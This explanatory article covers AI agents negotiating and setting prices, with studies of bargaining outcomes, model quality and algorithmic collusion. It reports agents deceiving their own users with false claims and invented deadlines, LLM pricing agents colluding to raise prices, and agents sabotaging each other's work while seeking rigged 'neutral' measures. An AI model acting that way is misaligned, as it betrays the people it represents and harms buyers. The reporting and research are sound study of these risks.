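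The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. Earnings rose 36% in a simple sale and 26% in a game about splitting $100, but did not clearly change in two games where the players divided several kinds of goods. This suggests that users helped their agents take a larger share rather than find better trades. If so, much of the gain came at the other side's expense and would shrink if both sides had a user. The simulated user was a capable model, and a real person might give worse advice.

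Agents with a user generally bargained harder than agents without one. They asked for more at first in most of the games, made smaller concessions and held out for longer, with about five offers per negotiation instead of three. They also presented a preference as a fixed limit more often, in 17% of runs instead of 3%. One user described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable.

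Some agents also misled their own users. One urged its user to accept a deal, claiming that the seller would not go any lower, although the seller had never said so. Another accepted an offer after promising to make a counteroffer, then blamed "the system". Agents misled their users at least once, for example with a false report or an invented deadline, in 14.3% of runs with a user. That figure has no baseline because an agent without a user has nobody to mislead in this way. Misconduct towards the other side can be compared, and it roughly doubled, from 2.6% without a user to 5.5% with one. Longer negotiations explained only about a third of that increase.

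Pan and colleagues then varied how much the user contributed. A passive user answered every question with a stock reply such as "I'll leave it to you". Another kind of user gave real advice before the bargaining started and stock replies afterwards.

| User's role | Change in earnings | Runs in which the agent misled its own user | Runs with misconduct towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | (baseline) | not possible | 2.6% |
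| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | about 4% |
| Advises at the start only | +7.0% | 8.8% | about 4% |
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The extra earnings depended on what the user said, but more than half of the misconduct towards the user occurred even when the user said nothing useful. Agents that misbehaved earned no more than those that didn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled its user in half of its runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in fewer than 2%, so the choice of model could affect honesty more than how closely the user watches the agent.

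### What would spread

A firm that keeps its most successful agents will favour those that do best on its measure of success. Suppose a landlord has two agents that perform as in the MIT results for rental contracts. If the landlord looks only at signed contracts, the agent with the colder prompt is ahead by about 90 points a deal. If the landlord counts every negotiation, including the failures, the warmer agent is ahead by about 226 points. Signed contracts are much easier to compare than deals that never happened, so firms may well discard the agent that earns them more.

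The entrants in the MIT competition did something similar. Among the 157 who competed in both rounds, most of the changes after the first round's results were towards less warmth and more dominance. Yet in the first round, warmth had raised earnings and dominance had made no clear difference. Many had expected a ruthless agent to win, according to Walsh, and they may have trusted that belief more than their scores.

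Misconduct would be even harder to select against. If misleading the user doesn't affect earnings, a firm that judges agents by earnings alone has no reason to prefer an honest one, and it would have to read the transcripts to tell which agents are honest.

How much a habit earns also depends on how common it is. Suppose that firms sometimes hire vans and sometimes rent them out, and that each firm uses the same agent for both. At first every agent accepts an even split of the $40 surplus, so each side gains $20. Then one firm switches to a hard agent that insists on $30, and the other agents give in and take $10. The firm now earns $10 more per deal, so its competitors begin to copy it. But two hard agents never reach a deal. Once half of the agents are hard, hard and soft agents both earn an average of $15 per negotiation, and no firm gains by switching. Every firm earns less than the original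 $20 because a quarter of negotiations now fail.

If a developer's model runs on both sides of most deals, making it a tougher bargainer would toughen nearly all the agents at once, and nearly all the deals would fail. The developer therefore has a reason to keep the model accommodating, even if each customer would like a tougher one for itself. Customers could still prompt their agents to bargain hard, but in Project Swap the instructions had less effect than the model.

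If firms used separate agents for hiring and for renting out, the two sides could develop different habits. If hard agents became slightly more common among owners, soft agents would start to do better among hirers, which would make hard bargaining even more profitable for owners. Eventually, every owner's agent might insist on $30 and every hirer's agent might accept $10. An observer would probably call this a convention, even though no agent would need to expect anything of the others. Each would have the habit that had survived on its side of the market, so a hirer's agent would accept $10 even from an owner willing to split evenly.

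Memory could turn such a habit into a real convention. A hirer's agent that keeps a record of past deals might learn that a certain owner never accepts a gain below $30, and stop asking for more than $10 for itself. It would then be acting on what it expects the owner to do, and it would ask for more if the owner softened. Neither the MIT competition nor the two October studies gave the agents records of earlier deals, so their results show how much a habit earns between strangers. Vaccaro and colleagues think that the benefits of warmth might grow as agents come to trust each other, or that agents might do best by shifting between warmth and dominance across negotiations. A supplier would have reason to return to an agent that treats it well, but it would also remember how little that agent had settled for last time.

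## Do people with better AI agents get better deals?

In Project Swap, changing an agent's model made more difference to how well it bargained than changing its instructions. Anthropic's earlier market, Project Deal, measured what a stronger model is worth in dollars.

### Sixty-nine people in four markets

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office who had things to sell, from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent then had $100 to spend, and the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without consulting anyone. In the run whose deals people honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

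The researchers ran this market four times in parallel with the same people, belongings and instructions. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Because this assignment was random, the results can't be due to shrewder people choosing Opus. Participants didn't learn how the runs differed until they had finished a survey.

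| Outcome | Opus 4.5 compared with Haiku 4.5 | Chance of a gap this large if the models were equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Likelihood that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 5.7% |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more | 3.0% |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less | 1.5% |

The two price figures are fixed-effects estimates, which compare prices for the same item across runs. A ruby sells for more than a mug no matter who negotiates, so if Opus agents happened to have more rubies to sell, a comparison of average prices would make Opus look like a better seller than it is. To avoid this, the researchers gave each item its own baseline price and estimated how far the sale price departed from it when Opus was selling or buying. The estimates are based on the 161 items that sold in at least two runs, since an item that sold only once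 has no other price to compare. One of these items was a broken folding bike, which the same person sold to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus.

Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers, while deals between two Opus agents averaged $18.63. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimate for buyers, probably in part because the two averages cover different items.

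The median item sold for $12, so a couple of dollars matters. The mean price, $20.05, is a better baseline for an average effect, and relative to it, having Haiku instead of Opus cost people 12% to 13% per item. The average participant in the real run made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, so someone with Haiku would have been about $14 worse off, not counting the deals that Haiku missed.

People were randomly assigned a model, but their trading partners were not random. Anthropic notes that Opus agents may have been better at finding promising deals, in which case the estimates overstate the effect of haggling alone. Asking an agent to bargain hard had little effect. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews.

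### Why people might not notice a worse agent

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Coin tosses would split 28 people at least that unevenly about a third of the time, so the group was too small to show whether people generally preferred their Opus results.

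Anthropic suggests that people with weaker agents may not realise they are losing out. But the participants saw their results from all four runs before ranking them, so perhaps they noticed the difference but cared more about which things they got than about a few dollars. One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned, and a lower price would hardly have made up for that. In an ordinary market, people would have less to compare, because each would see only their own agent's deal.

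### Weak buyers, weak sellers and broken budgets

Project Deal compared two models from one company in a friendly market of colleagues. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from three developers on sales of electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated.

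To measure the losses from a mismatch between agents, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three others as weak ones. The table covers the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail | Change in amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
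| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

Weak agents lost much more as sellers than as buyers. The last column understates the sellers' losses, because their costs stay the same when the price falls. If a product normally sells for $100 and costs the seller $80, a price 14% lower cuts the profit from $20 to $6.

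The retail price probably limited buyers' losses. Even a strong buyer got only about 6% off, so a weak one would have had to pay above retail to do much more than 6% worse. Items in Project Deal had no posted retail price, and using the weaker model cost buyers nearly as much as it cost sellers. The 2% figure may therefore be too low for second-hand goods, freight or anything else without a price that both sides can look up.

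Some agents made costlier mistakes by going over the buyer's budget. Qwen2.5-7B did this in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while six of the other seven models did so in less than 3%. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, the buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent agreed to $900. Agents never went over a budget that was at or above the retail price, and they overspent most often when the budget was very low, so the people with the least to spare faced most of this risk.

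Generous budgets also sometimes led several models to pay more than the retail price, often after telling the seller's agent how much they could spend. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of this difference is unavoidable because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount, but that doesn't explain paying more than retail. A wealthy user might do better by telling the agent what the item is worth rather than how much money they have.

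Better instructions might prevent many of these failures, because Zhu and colleagues deliberately did little to refine their prompts. In their tests, GPT-4.1 and o3 went over budget in 2% to 3% of cases. A Yale group told the same two models to check every price against their limit step by step, and as buyers the models exceeded that limit less than 1% of the time. The two groups used different products and limits, so the comparison is only suggestive.

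### How five models ranked

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), by a Yale group, reports a tournament among five models. Yale featured the work in a December 2026 news roundup (Newsroom America, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks*, 2026), but the paper dates from April, and newer models have since replaced all five.

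Every model bargained with every model, including itself, as both buyer and seller. Each of the 25 pairings covered the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. In 400 of the listings, the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so a deal could benefit both. In the other 200, it was below, and the right move was to walk away. Each agent knew only its own limit. The seller posted a first price, and the two then had up to ten rounds to agree.

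Each score below is the average share of the surplus that a model won when a deal was possible, counting failed talks as zero. The last column gives the developers' list prices at the time. A token is a fragment of text, usually shorter than a word.

| Model | Score as buyer | Score as seller | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% | $8.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% | $10.00 |
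| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% | $1.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% | $8.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% | $2.50 |

As a seller, o3 opened at three times its minimum price on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, and it then lowered its price faster than any of them. This let it test how much each buyer would pay and still close 96% of possible deals. It took 88% of the surplus when the buyer was Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 68% when the buyer was another copy of o3. In the van-hire market, where the surplus is $40, those shares mean prices of about $95 and $87, so a hirer facing an o3 seller would save about $8 per hire by switching from Flash to o3.

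Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and gave up on talks soonest. It won the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. In the MIT competition, warm agents closed more deals, but warmth there described how an agent treated the other side, while the Yale researchers measured how quickly an agent moved its price. A friendly agent can still concede slowly, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

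Weak buying agents did worst on cheap goods. Flash won 17% of the surplus when its price limit was in the lowest fifth and 30% when the limit was in the highest fifth, while o3 won between 44% and 50% at every level. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that a wide gap between the two sides' limits makes up for clumsy bargaining. If so, a weak agent costs its user proportionately more on small purchases than on large ones.

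As a buyer, o3 also talked some sellers' agents into losses. In the 200 listings where no deal could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its own minimum price 11.5% of the time, and Flash did so 9.5% of the time. This never happened when o3 was also the seller.

### From money to a better deal

Money could improve a deal in at least four ways, by buying a stronger model, more computing for each negotiation, a wider search for trading partners, or better data. Only the advantage of a stronger model has solid evidence, which comes from Project Deal and both tournaments.

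A more expensive model doesn't always bargain better. GPT-4.1 and o3 had the same list price, but o3 won far more. DeepSeek-V3 cost about a seventh as much as GPT-4.1 and did slightly better as a buyer.

None of the three studies had a model negotiate against a copy of itself that was given more computing. The winner, o3, reasons at length before it answers, but it also differs from the other models in many other ways. Users pay for that reasoning as output, so its deals cost more than the list price suggests. Longer talks can also destroy value. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts and found that agents captured 95% of the possible surplus before counting the cost of delay. The agents took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 for an ideal bargainer, and that delay used up 21% to 34% of the surplus.

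These experiments did not vary how widely agents searched, but the value of a wider search is easy to calculate. Suppose owners' quotes for a van are spread evenly between $60 and $100. A single quote averages $80, the lowest of three averages $70 and the lowest of nine averages $64. Each extra quote helps less than the one before, so a small firm that gathers nine gets most of the benefit that a rival gets from hundreds. In Project Deal, an Opus agent asked $60 for a ruby and several buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer negotiated it down to $35.

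Agents have so far made poor use of data, although it should help them, since in Young's model the better-informed side ends up with more. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side valued. These agents took the information in accurately and early, but they did not reliably get better terms and often made concessions without getting enough in return. People seem to gain more from experience. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of 25 million eBay negotiations in which experienced traders captured more of the surplus.

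No one has yet measured whether richer people use better models and get better prices as a result. Project Deal gave everyone the same $100 and assigned the models at random, which is a good way to measure a model's effect but can't show whether richer people would end up with better models.

### Will falling prices even things out?

Strong models may soon be cheap enough for everyone. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Other estimates vary widely. One cited in *The Price of Progress* puts the yearly fall at about 25-fold on one mathematics benchmark and threefold on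 another. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less.

None of these benchmarks tests bargaining, but cheap models can improve at that too. Bergemann and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on transcripts of a stronger model negotiating with itself. When Qwen3-8B was the buyer facing GPT-4.1, this training raised the proportion of possible deals it closed from 54% to 70%, and its share of the surplus in them from 22% to 41%. A further round of training that rewarded closing deals erased the gain in its share of the surplus.

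Cheaper models help both sides, however, and how they split the surplus depends on how their agents compare. Against the same o3 seller, a buyer using Flash kept 12% of the surplus, while one using o3 kept 32%. If shoppers run last year's best model and retailers run this year's, shoppers could keep getting worse deals no matter how cheap both models become.

Giving both sides the same model does not guarantee an even split either. The seller took 52% of the surplus when DeepSeek-V3 bargained with itself, and 68% when o3 did. The seller always named the first price, and o3 gained more from that advantage. In the van market, moving both sides from DeepSeek-V3 to o3 would raise the price from about $81 to $87.

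A stronger agent may have little advantage over a weaker one that reliably keeps to its limits and is slow to concede. In the donation game, a small model trained to refuse lost very little even to a trained requester. But no one has shown that this holds for deals in which both sides have something to gain.

Knowing which model to buy may already matter more than its price. At list price, 100,000 tokens of output from o3 cost 80 cents, and using o3 instead of Flash would save a hirer $8. But the hirer would first have to know about the saving. Anthropic used 782 deals, many of them over the same items, to detect a gap of about $2.50. A large retailer could run a comparable test on its own purchases in a week, but someone who hires a van twice a year makes too few deals to run one. Wealth may therefore bring an advantage even when everyone can afford the best agent, because wealthier buyers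 are better able to compare agents.

### Can a price gap turn into a convention?

A hirer who pays $95 instead of $87 because of a weak agent loses $8 once, but repeated dealing could make the loss permanent. Suppose the owners' agents keep records and notice that hirers using a certain model usually pay about $95, while others pay $87. The agents start quoting those hirers higher prices. At this stage the owners are taking advantage of a habit the model learned in training, and a hirer who switched to a better model would pay $87 on the next deal.

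The gap becomes a convention once both sides rely on the old invoices. Even a better agent then reads them, expects the owner to hold out for $95, and pays it. The price would stay at $95 after the weak agent that caused it is gone.

Project Deal and the two tournaments did not test for this, but they show that some of the conditions for it exist. Sellers' agents already adjust to the buyer within a single negotiation, as o3 did with Flash, and some raise their price when a buyer reveals a large budget. Cosentino and colleagues found that final terms depended heavily on opening offers, so a higher first quote to a weak agent would probably lead to a higher final price. The better prices that Maersk's system got from repeat suppliers may mean that it was learning how low each would go, though there could be other reasons.

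Competition works against such a gap. If one owner charges a hirer $95 when others pay $87, a second owner can offer $91, and both the hirer and the second owner gain. But the hirer's agent has to ask the second owner, and an agent that asks several owners may get a lower price than a more capable one that negotiates with only one. Asking around would help much less if all the owners' agents used the same records or ran the same model, and so quoted that hirer the same high price.

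## When do pricing agents settle on prices that hurt buyers?

Asking several owners for a quote helps a hirer only if the owners' agents compete. If no agent expects to gain from cutting its price, every quote will be high, and the convention will benefit the owners at the hirers' expense. Economists call a price supracompetitive if it is higher than independent competition would produce. To economists, sellers collude when they keep prices high by punishing anyone who undercuts. If they do this without communicating, the collusion is tacit.

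### What stops a seller from cutting its price

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built a simulated market that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later reused. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, and each unit costs them $1 to supply. In the later version there are, in effect, 100 customers a round, who buy from one seller or from neither. The demand formula gives these results:

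| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | Customers who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.29 | $22.29 | 94 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $33.75 | $33.75 | 73 |
| First charges $1.66, second charges $1.92 | about $41 | about $20 | 84 |

When both sellers charge $1.47, neither can earn more by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. A company that owned both products would charge $1.92, the joint monopoly price. If both sellers raise their price from $1.47 to $1.92, together they earn about $23 more per round, while customers lose about $39, counting both the higher price and the purchases they give up.

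Once both sellers charge $1.92, either can gain about $7 in one round by cutting its price to $1.66, mostly by taking its rival's customers. If the rival then charges $1.47 for one round and the first seller does the same, each earns $11 less in that round than it did at $1.92. The cut therefore loses money overall if the seller values a dollar of next round's profit at more than about 63 cents today. If the rival would stay at $1.47 forever, that threshold falls to about 39 cents.

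Neither seller has to announce a threat, because each only has to expect the other to react. High prices sustained this way are a convention, because competitive pricing would have been stable too, and also a norm, because sellers punish price cuts. Software makes the punishment faster. As Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, an algorithm can spot a price cut and respond so quickly that the seller who made it has little time to profit.

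### Programs that learned to punish

Calvano and colleagues wanted to know whether simple software would discover such a strategy on its own. They used Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from trial and error which action pays best in each situation. Each program could charge 15 different prices and remembered only the last round. That makes 225 possible situations, one for each pair of last-round prices. The program keeps a score for every price in every situation, 3,375 scores in all. In each round it does the following:

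1. It looks up the current situation and usually charges the price with the highest score there. Sometimes it picks a price at random, which it does often at first and hardly ever by the end.
2. It sees its profit and the new situation. To the profit it adds 95% of the best score in the new situation, which is its estimate of what later rounds will bring.
3. It moves the score of the price it charged 15% of the way towards that total.

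If the old score was 600, the profit was $30 and the best score in the new situation is 620, the total is 619 and the score rises to 602.85. In symbols, the new score is

(1 − α) × *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

where *s* is the situation, *a* the price, π the profit and *s*′ the new situation. Here α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95.

The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, running each 1,000 times. On average, the programs captured 70% to 90% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, or about $30 to $33 a round in the market above. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, the programs captured 85% of the gap with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

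The outcome depended on the history of each pair of programs. Both ended up charging the same fixed price in only a little over a quarter of runs. In the rest, they charged different prices, moved through a repeating cycle of prices, or both. When one seller had lower costs, the other earned most of the extra profit.

High prices alone would not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting pays. So the researchers let the programs settle and then forced one to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging $1.78, the other program dropped its price to about $1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. In most cases the punishment ended within five to seven rounds, and prices returned to their earlier level. The cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time and typically cost the program that made it 3% to 4% of its long-run profit. After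 a small forced cut, both programs charged even less in the next round, which they would not have done if prices were drifting back to normal.

Calvano and colleagues also tested programs that could not use punishment, because they had no memory or gave little weight to future profits. Those programs priced close to the competitive level.

The main weakness of this experiment is how long the learning took. With mid-range settings, a run needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which is 97 years if the agents set one price an hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open question. A firm would also lose profit while its agent tried prices at random.

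### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Since 2013, they have had to report every price change to a government unit in real time. The government wanted to help drivers find cheap petrol, but the same data let a station's software track rivals' prices. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

Gas stations do not disclose whether they use pricing algorithms, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. According to Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, the team used four markers, including how often a station changed its price and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two markers shifted within four weeks, and about 20% of stations met this test.

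Adopters might have had higher margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) anyway, for instance because they had better managers. To get around this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Head offices often subsidise new technology, and their decisions should have little to do with conditions at any one station. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%.

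Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all of them adopted the software, and did not rise otherwise. Better demand forecasts should have helped isolated stations too, so this pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

The timing fits too. In an earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a two-station area had adopted pricing programs. The stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The simulations needed far longer than a year, but commercial programs train on past data before they start. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the programs and could not see whether neighbouring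 stations had bought the same one. They also stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand.

### How a prompt can raise prices

Language models are already trained, so they don't need a long training period in the market. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the two-seller market for 300 rounds. Each agent received the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It wasn't told the demand formula or that its rival was software, and it could communicate only through its prices.

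The researchers told every agent to maximise long-run profit, but ended the prompt in one of two ways. In the profit prompt, they told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the volume prompt, they reminded it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Agents given the profit prompt could state this without the reminder when asked.

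Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, although no ordinary merchant would see anything improper in the wording of either. With the volume prompt, the average price in the last 50 rounds was $1.69 and each seller earned about $28.60. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

Part of the difference comes from agents trying to avoid price wars. The researchers restarted the runs from an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. On average, the agent then charged about 4 cents more than it had originally. A sentence about undercutting lowered its price by about the same amount.

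The agents retaliated only mildly against price cuts. For every 10 cents one seller cut its price, the other cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round with the profit prompt, and by a fifth of a cent with the volume prompt. Even at the higher rate, a cut from $1.92 to $1.66 would provoke a response of less than 3 cents, far too little to cancel the $7 gain. Big cuts may provoke more than the average suggests, but fear of price wars seems to have kept prices up more than actual retaliation did.

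Q-learning programs start with no information about their rivals, so they can learn to expect punishment only through repeated dealing. A language model may bring that expectation from its training, which would explain some of this pricing, but Fish and colleagues could not identify the source.

Economic theory predicts that sellers who care less about the future will collude less. To make the agents less patient, the researchers added a statement to the volume prompt that earlier profit is always better than later profit. Prices stayed the same, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often.

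In February 2026, Fish and colleagues tested the profit prompt again with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced. The average price was $1.79, and the average profit was $27.19, which captured a little under half of the possible gain over competition. That is less than GPT-4 gained from the same prompt, but still well above the competitive level. Their related work found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

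Agents that buy can do similar harm to a seller. In repeated auctions between two bidders, GPT-4 agents bid well below what the item was worth to them when told in the prompt that lower bids bring higher profits, but bid almost the full value when told that higher bids win more often.

### Agents that can talk to each other

Real agents may be able to message each other as well as watch each other's prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents all paid the same wholesale price of 10 and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

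Among people, that would be an ordinary cartel. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because sellers of identical goods also match prices when they compete hard, and Anthropic does not report how far above 10 the prices were.

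Sellers can hurt buyers without agreeing on any price if they divide up the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model sellers that could supply several products did this. If one van-hire firm's agent stopped offering large vans and its rival's stopped offering small ones, each firm could charge its customers more without matching the other's prices.

Other experiments in Anthropic's study suggest that agents running the same model might collude so easily because they tend to make the same choices. In one, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared software project the same name. But this similarity can also end cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards.

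Whether agents worked well together depended on the task. A team of 45 agents searching software for security flaws found 266, while agents working separately found 21, but the team used about four times as much computing and searched more widely. In the code that both searched, they were about equally efficient. In another test, three agents were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and they sabotaged each other's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of these conflicts ended in a truce. Some Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a performance contest, and one agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

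### When different algorithms meet

These results depend on which algorithms compete. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two identical language-model agents colluded readily, but a language model and a Q-learning program did not. The language model used its prices to signal willingness to cooperate, but the Q-learning program could not interpret the signals. The language model then switched to defensive pricing, which shows that its high prices depended on its rival's response. Prices still had not settled after 1,000 rounds.

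The study suggests that policymakers should encourage competing firms to use different kinds of algorithm, but small differences may not be enough to keep prices competitive. When Fish and colleagues gave one GPT-4 agent the profit prompt and the other the volume prompt, both still charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the volume prompt charged less and earned more than its rival, so a firm that compared its agent's earnings with a rival's might choose the volume prompt, which was better for customers.

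The design of simpler learning programs also affects prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showing that whether prices end up competitive can depend on whether a program also learns what it would have earned at other prices. Simulations with one kind of program show that collusion can happen without anyone intending it, but because results depend on the design, they can't show how common collusion is in real markets, where firms rarely disclose what they use.

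### High prices without threats

Prices can also rise when no seller punishes anyone, for example when the sellers' programs make the same mistake. Suppose both sellers in the example charge $1.47 and their programs ignore each other. A seller that raises its price to $1.66 alone drops from 47 customers to 30, but if both happen to raise their prices together, each keeps 44. A program that tracks only its own sales would then estimate that the increase loses few customers, and would keep the higher price. Agents that run the same model and tend to act alike might make this mistake more often.

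Calvano and colleagues rule this out for their own programs. In about half of the runs they studied most closely, each program's final strategy was the best possible reply to the other's, and in the rest it was usually close. The petrol data don't allow such a check, but the year's delay and the immediate matching of price cuts make a simple mistake less likely.

Differences in speed can have a similar effect. Suppose one seller changes its price once a week and the other's software responds within minutes. The slower seller has less reason to cut its price, because it knows the faster one will cut too and few extra customers will come. The faster seller simply picks its most profitable price each time, without threatening anyone. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Brown and MacKay showed that when only some sellers adopt faster pricing technology, prices rise for all of them. In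 the German data, however, margins did not change where only some of the stations had adopted pricing software.

Sellers may also exploit buyers' agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites Affonso's work on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit biases in customers' AI shopping agents. Customers lose out even though the platform and the sellers never agree on anything.

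A price of $1.92 hurts buyers equally whether threats, mistakes or speed keep it there. But the cause matters for the remedy, because a regulator that searches for threats will miss high prices that don't depend on them.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

Competition law mostly targets agreements. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers agreements and concerted practices. Clark and Ershov conclude that in most jurisdictions a firm would not break the law by adopting pricing software on its own, even if its rivals did so too and prices rose.

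This focus makes sense because high prices can have innocent causes, such as rising costs, and a court can't see the rule a human manager uses to set prices. Messages between competitors are much clearer evidence. With software, however, investigators can examine or test the pricing rule itself. Clark and Ershov suggest running algorithms through simulated markets before firms use them and flagging any that punish price cuts. Calvano and colleagues essentially ran such a test when they forced a price cut.

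It would be harder to apply to language models because they have no pricing rule written in their code. Fish and colleagues' results show that a regulator would have to test each firm's prompt as well as its model. The regulator could not rely on asking the model, since GPT-4 answered that it would not help sellers collude. Firms may still have to answer for what their software does. "'The model did it' is not compliance," said Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, in a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote.

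A ban on pricing algorithms would have drawbacks. Fisher (2025), of the American Antitrust Institute, summarises the arguments made by the algorithms' defenders. Some evidence suggests that algorithms make rents respond faster to the market, so rents fall further in a downturn. Better forecasts could also tempt a cartel's members to undercut the agreed price when they expect high demand.

### RealPage and the new state laws

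When competitors use the same pricing program, lawyers can look for an agreement in that shared use. If each firm sends its data to the same supplier and follows its recommendations, the supplier may act as the hub of a cartel even if the firms never speak to each other. This is the theory behind the lawsuits against RealPage, in which tenants and governments accuse landlords of using the company's rent-recommendation software to fix prices.

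Most results so far are settlements. In the tenants' case, a federal court has approved payments of nearly $360 million (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The money comes from settlements with multiple landlords (Law360, *Renters Seek Final OK For $360M RealPage Antitrust Deals*). The landlord LivCor also agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*).

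RealPage itself settled with the federal government on terms that the Justice Department announced in November 2025. Its software may no longer use competing landlords' private data to set current rents, and any private data it trains on must be at least a year old. A group of states argues that the deal does not end their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for the District of Columbia's jury trial, Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports.

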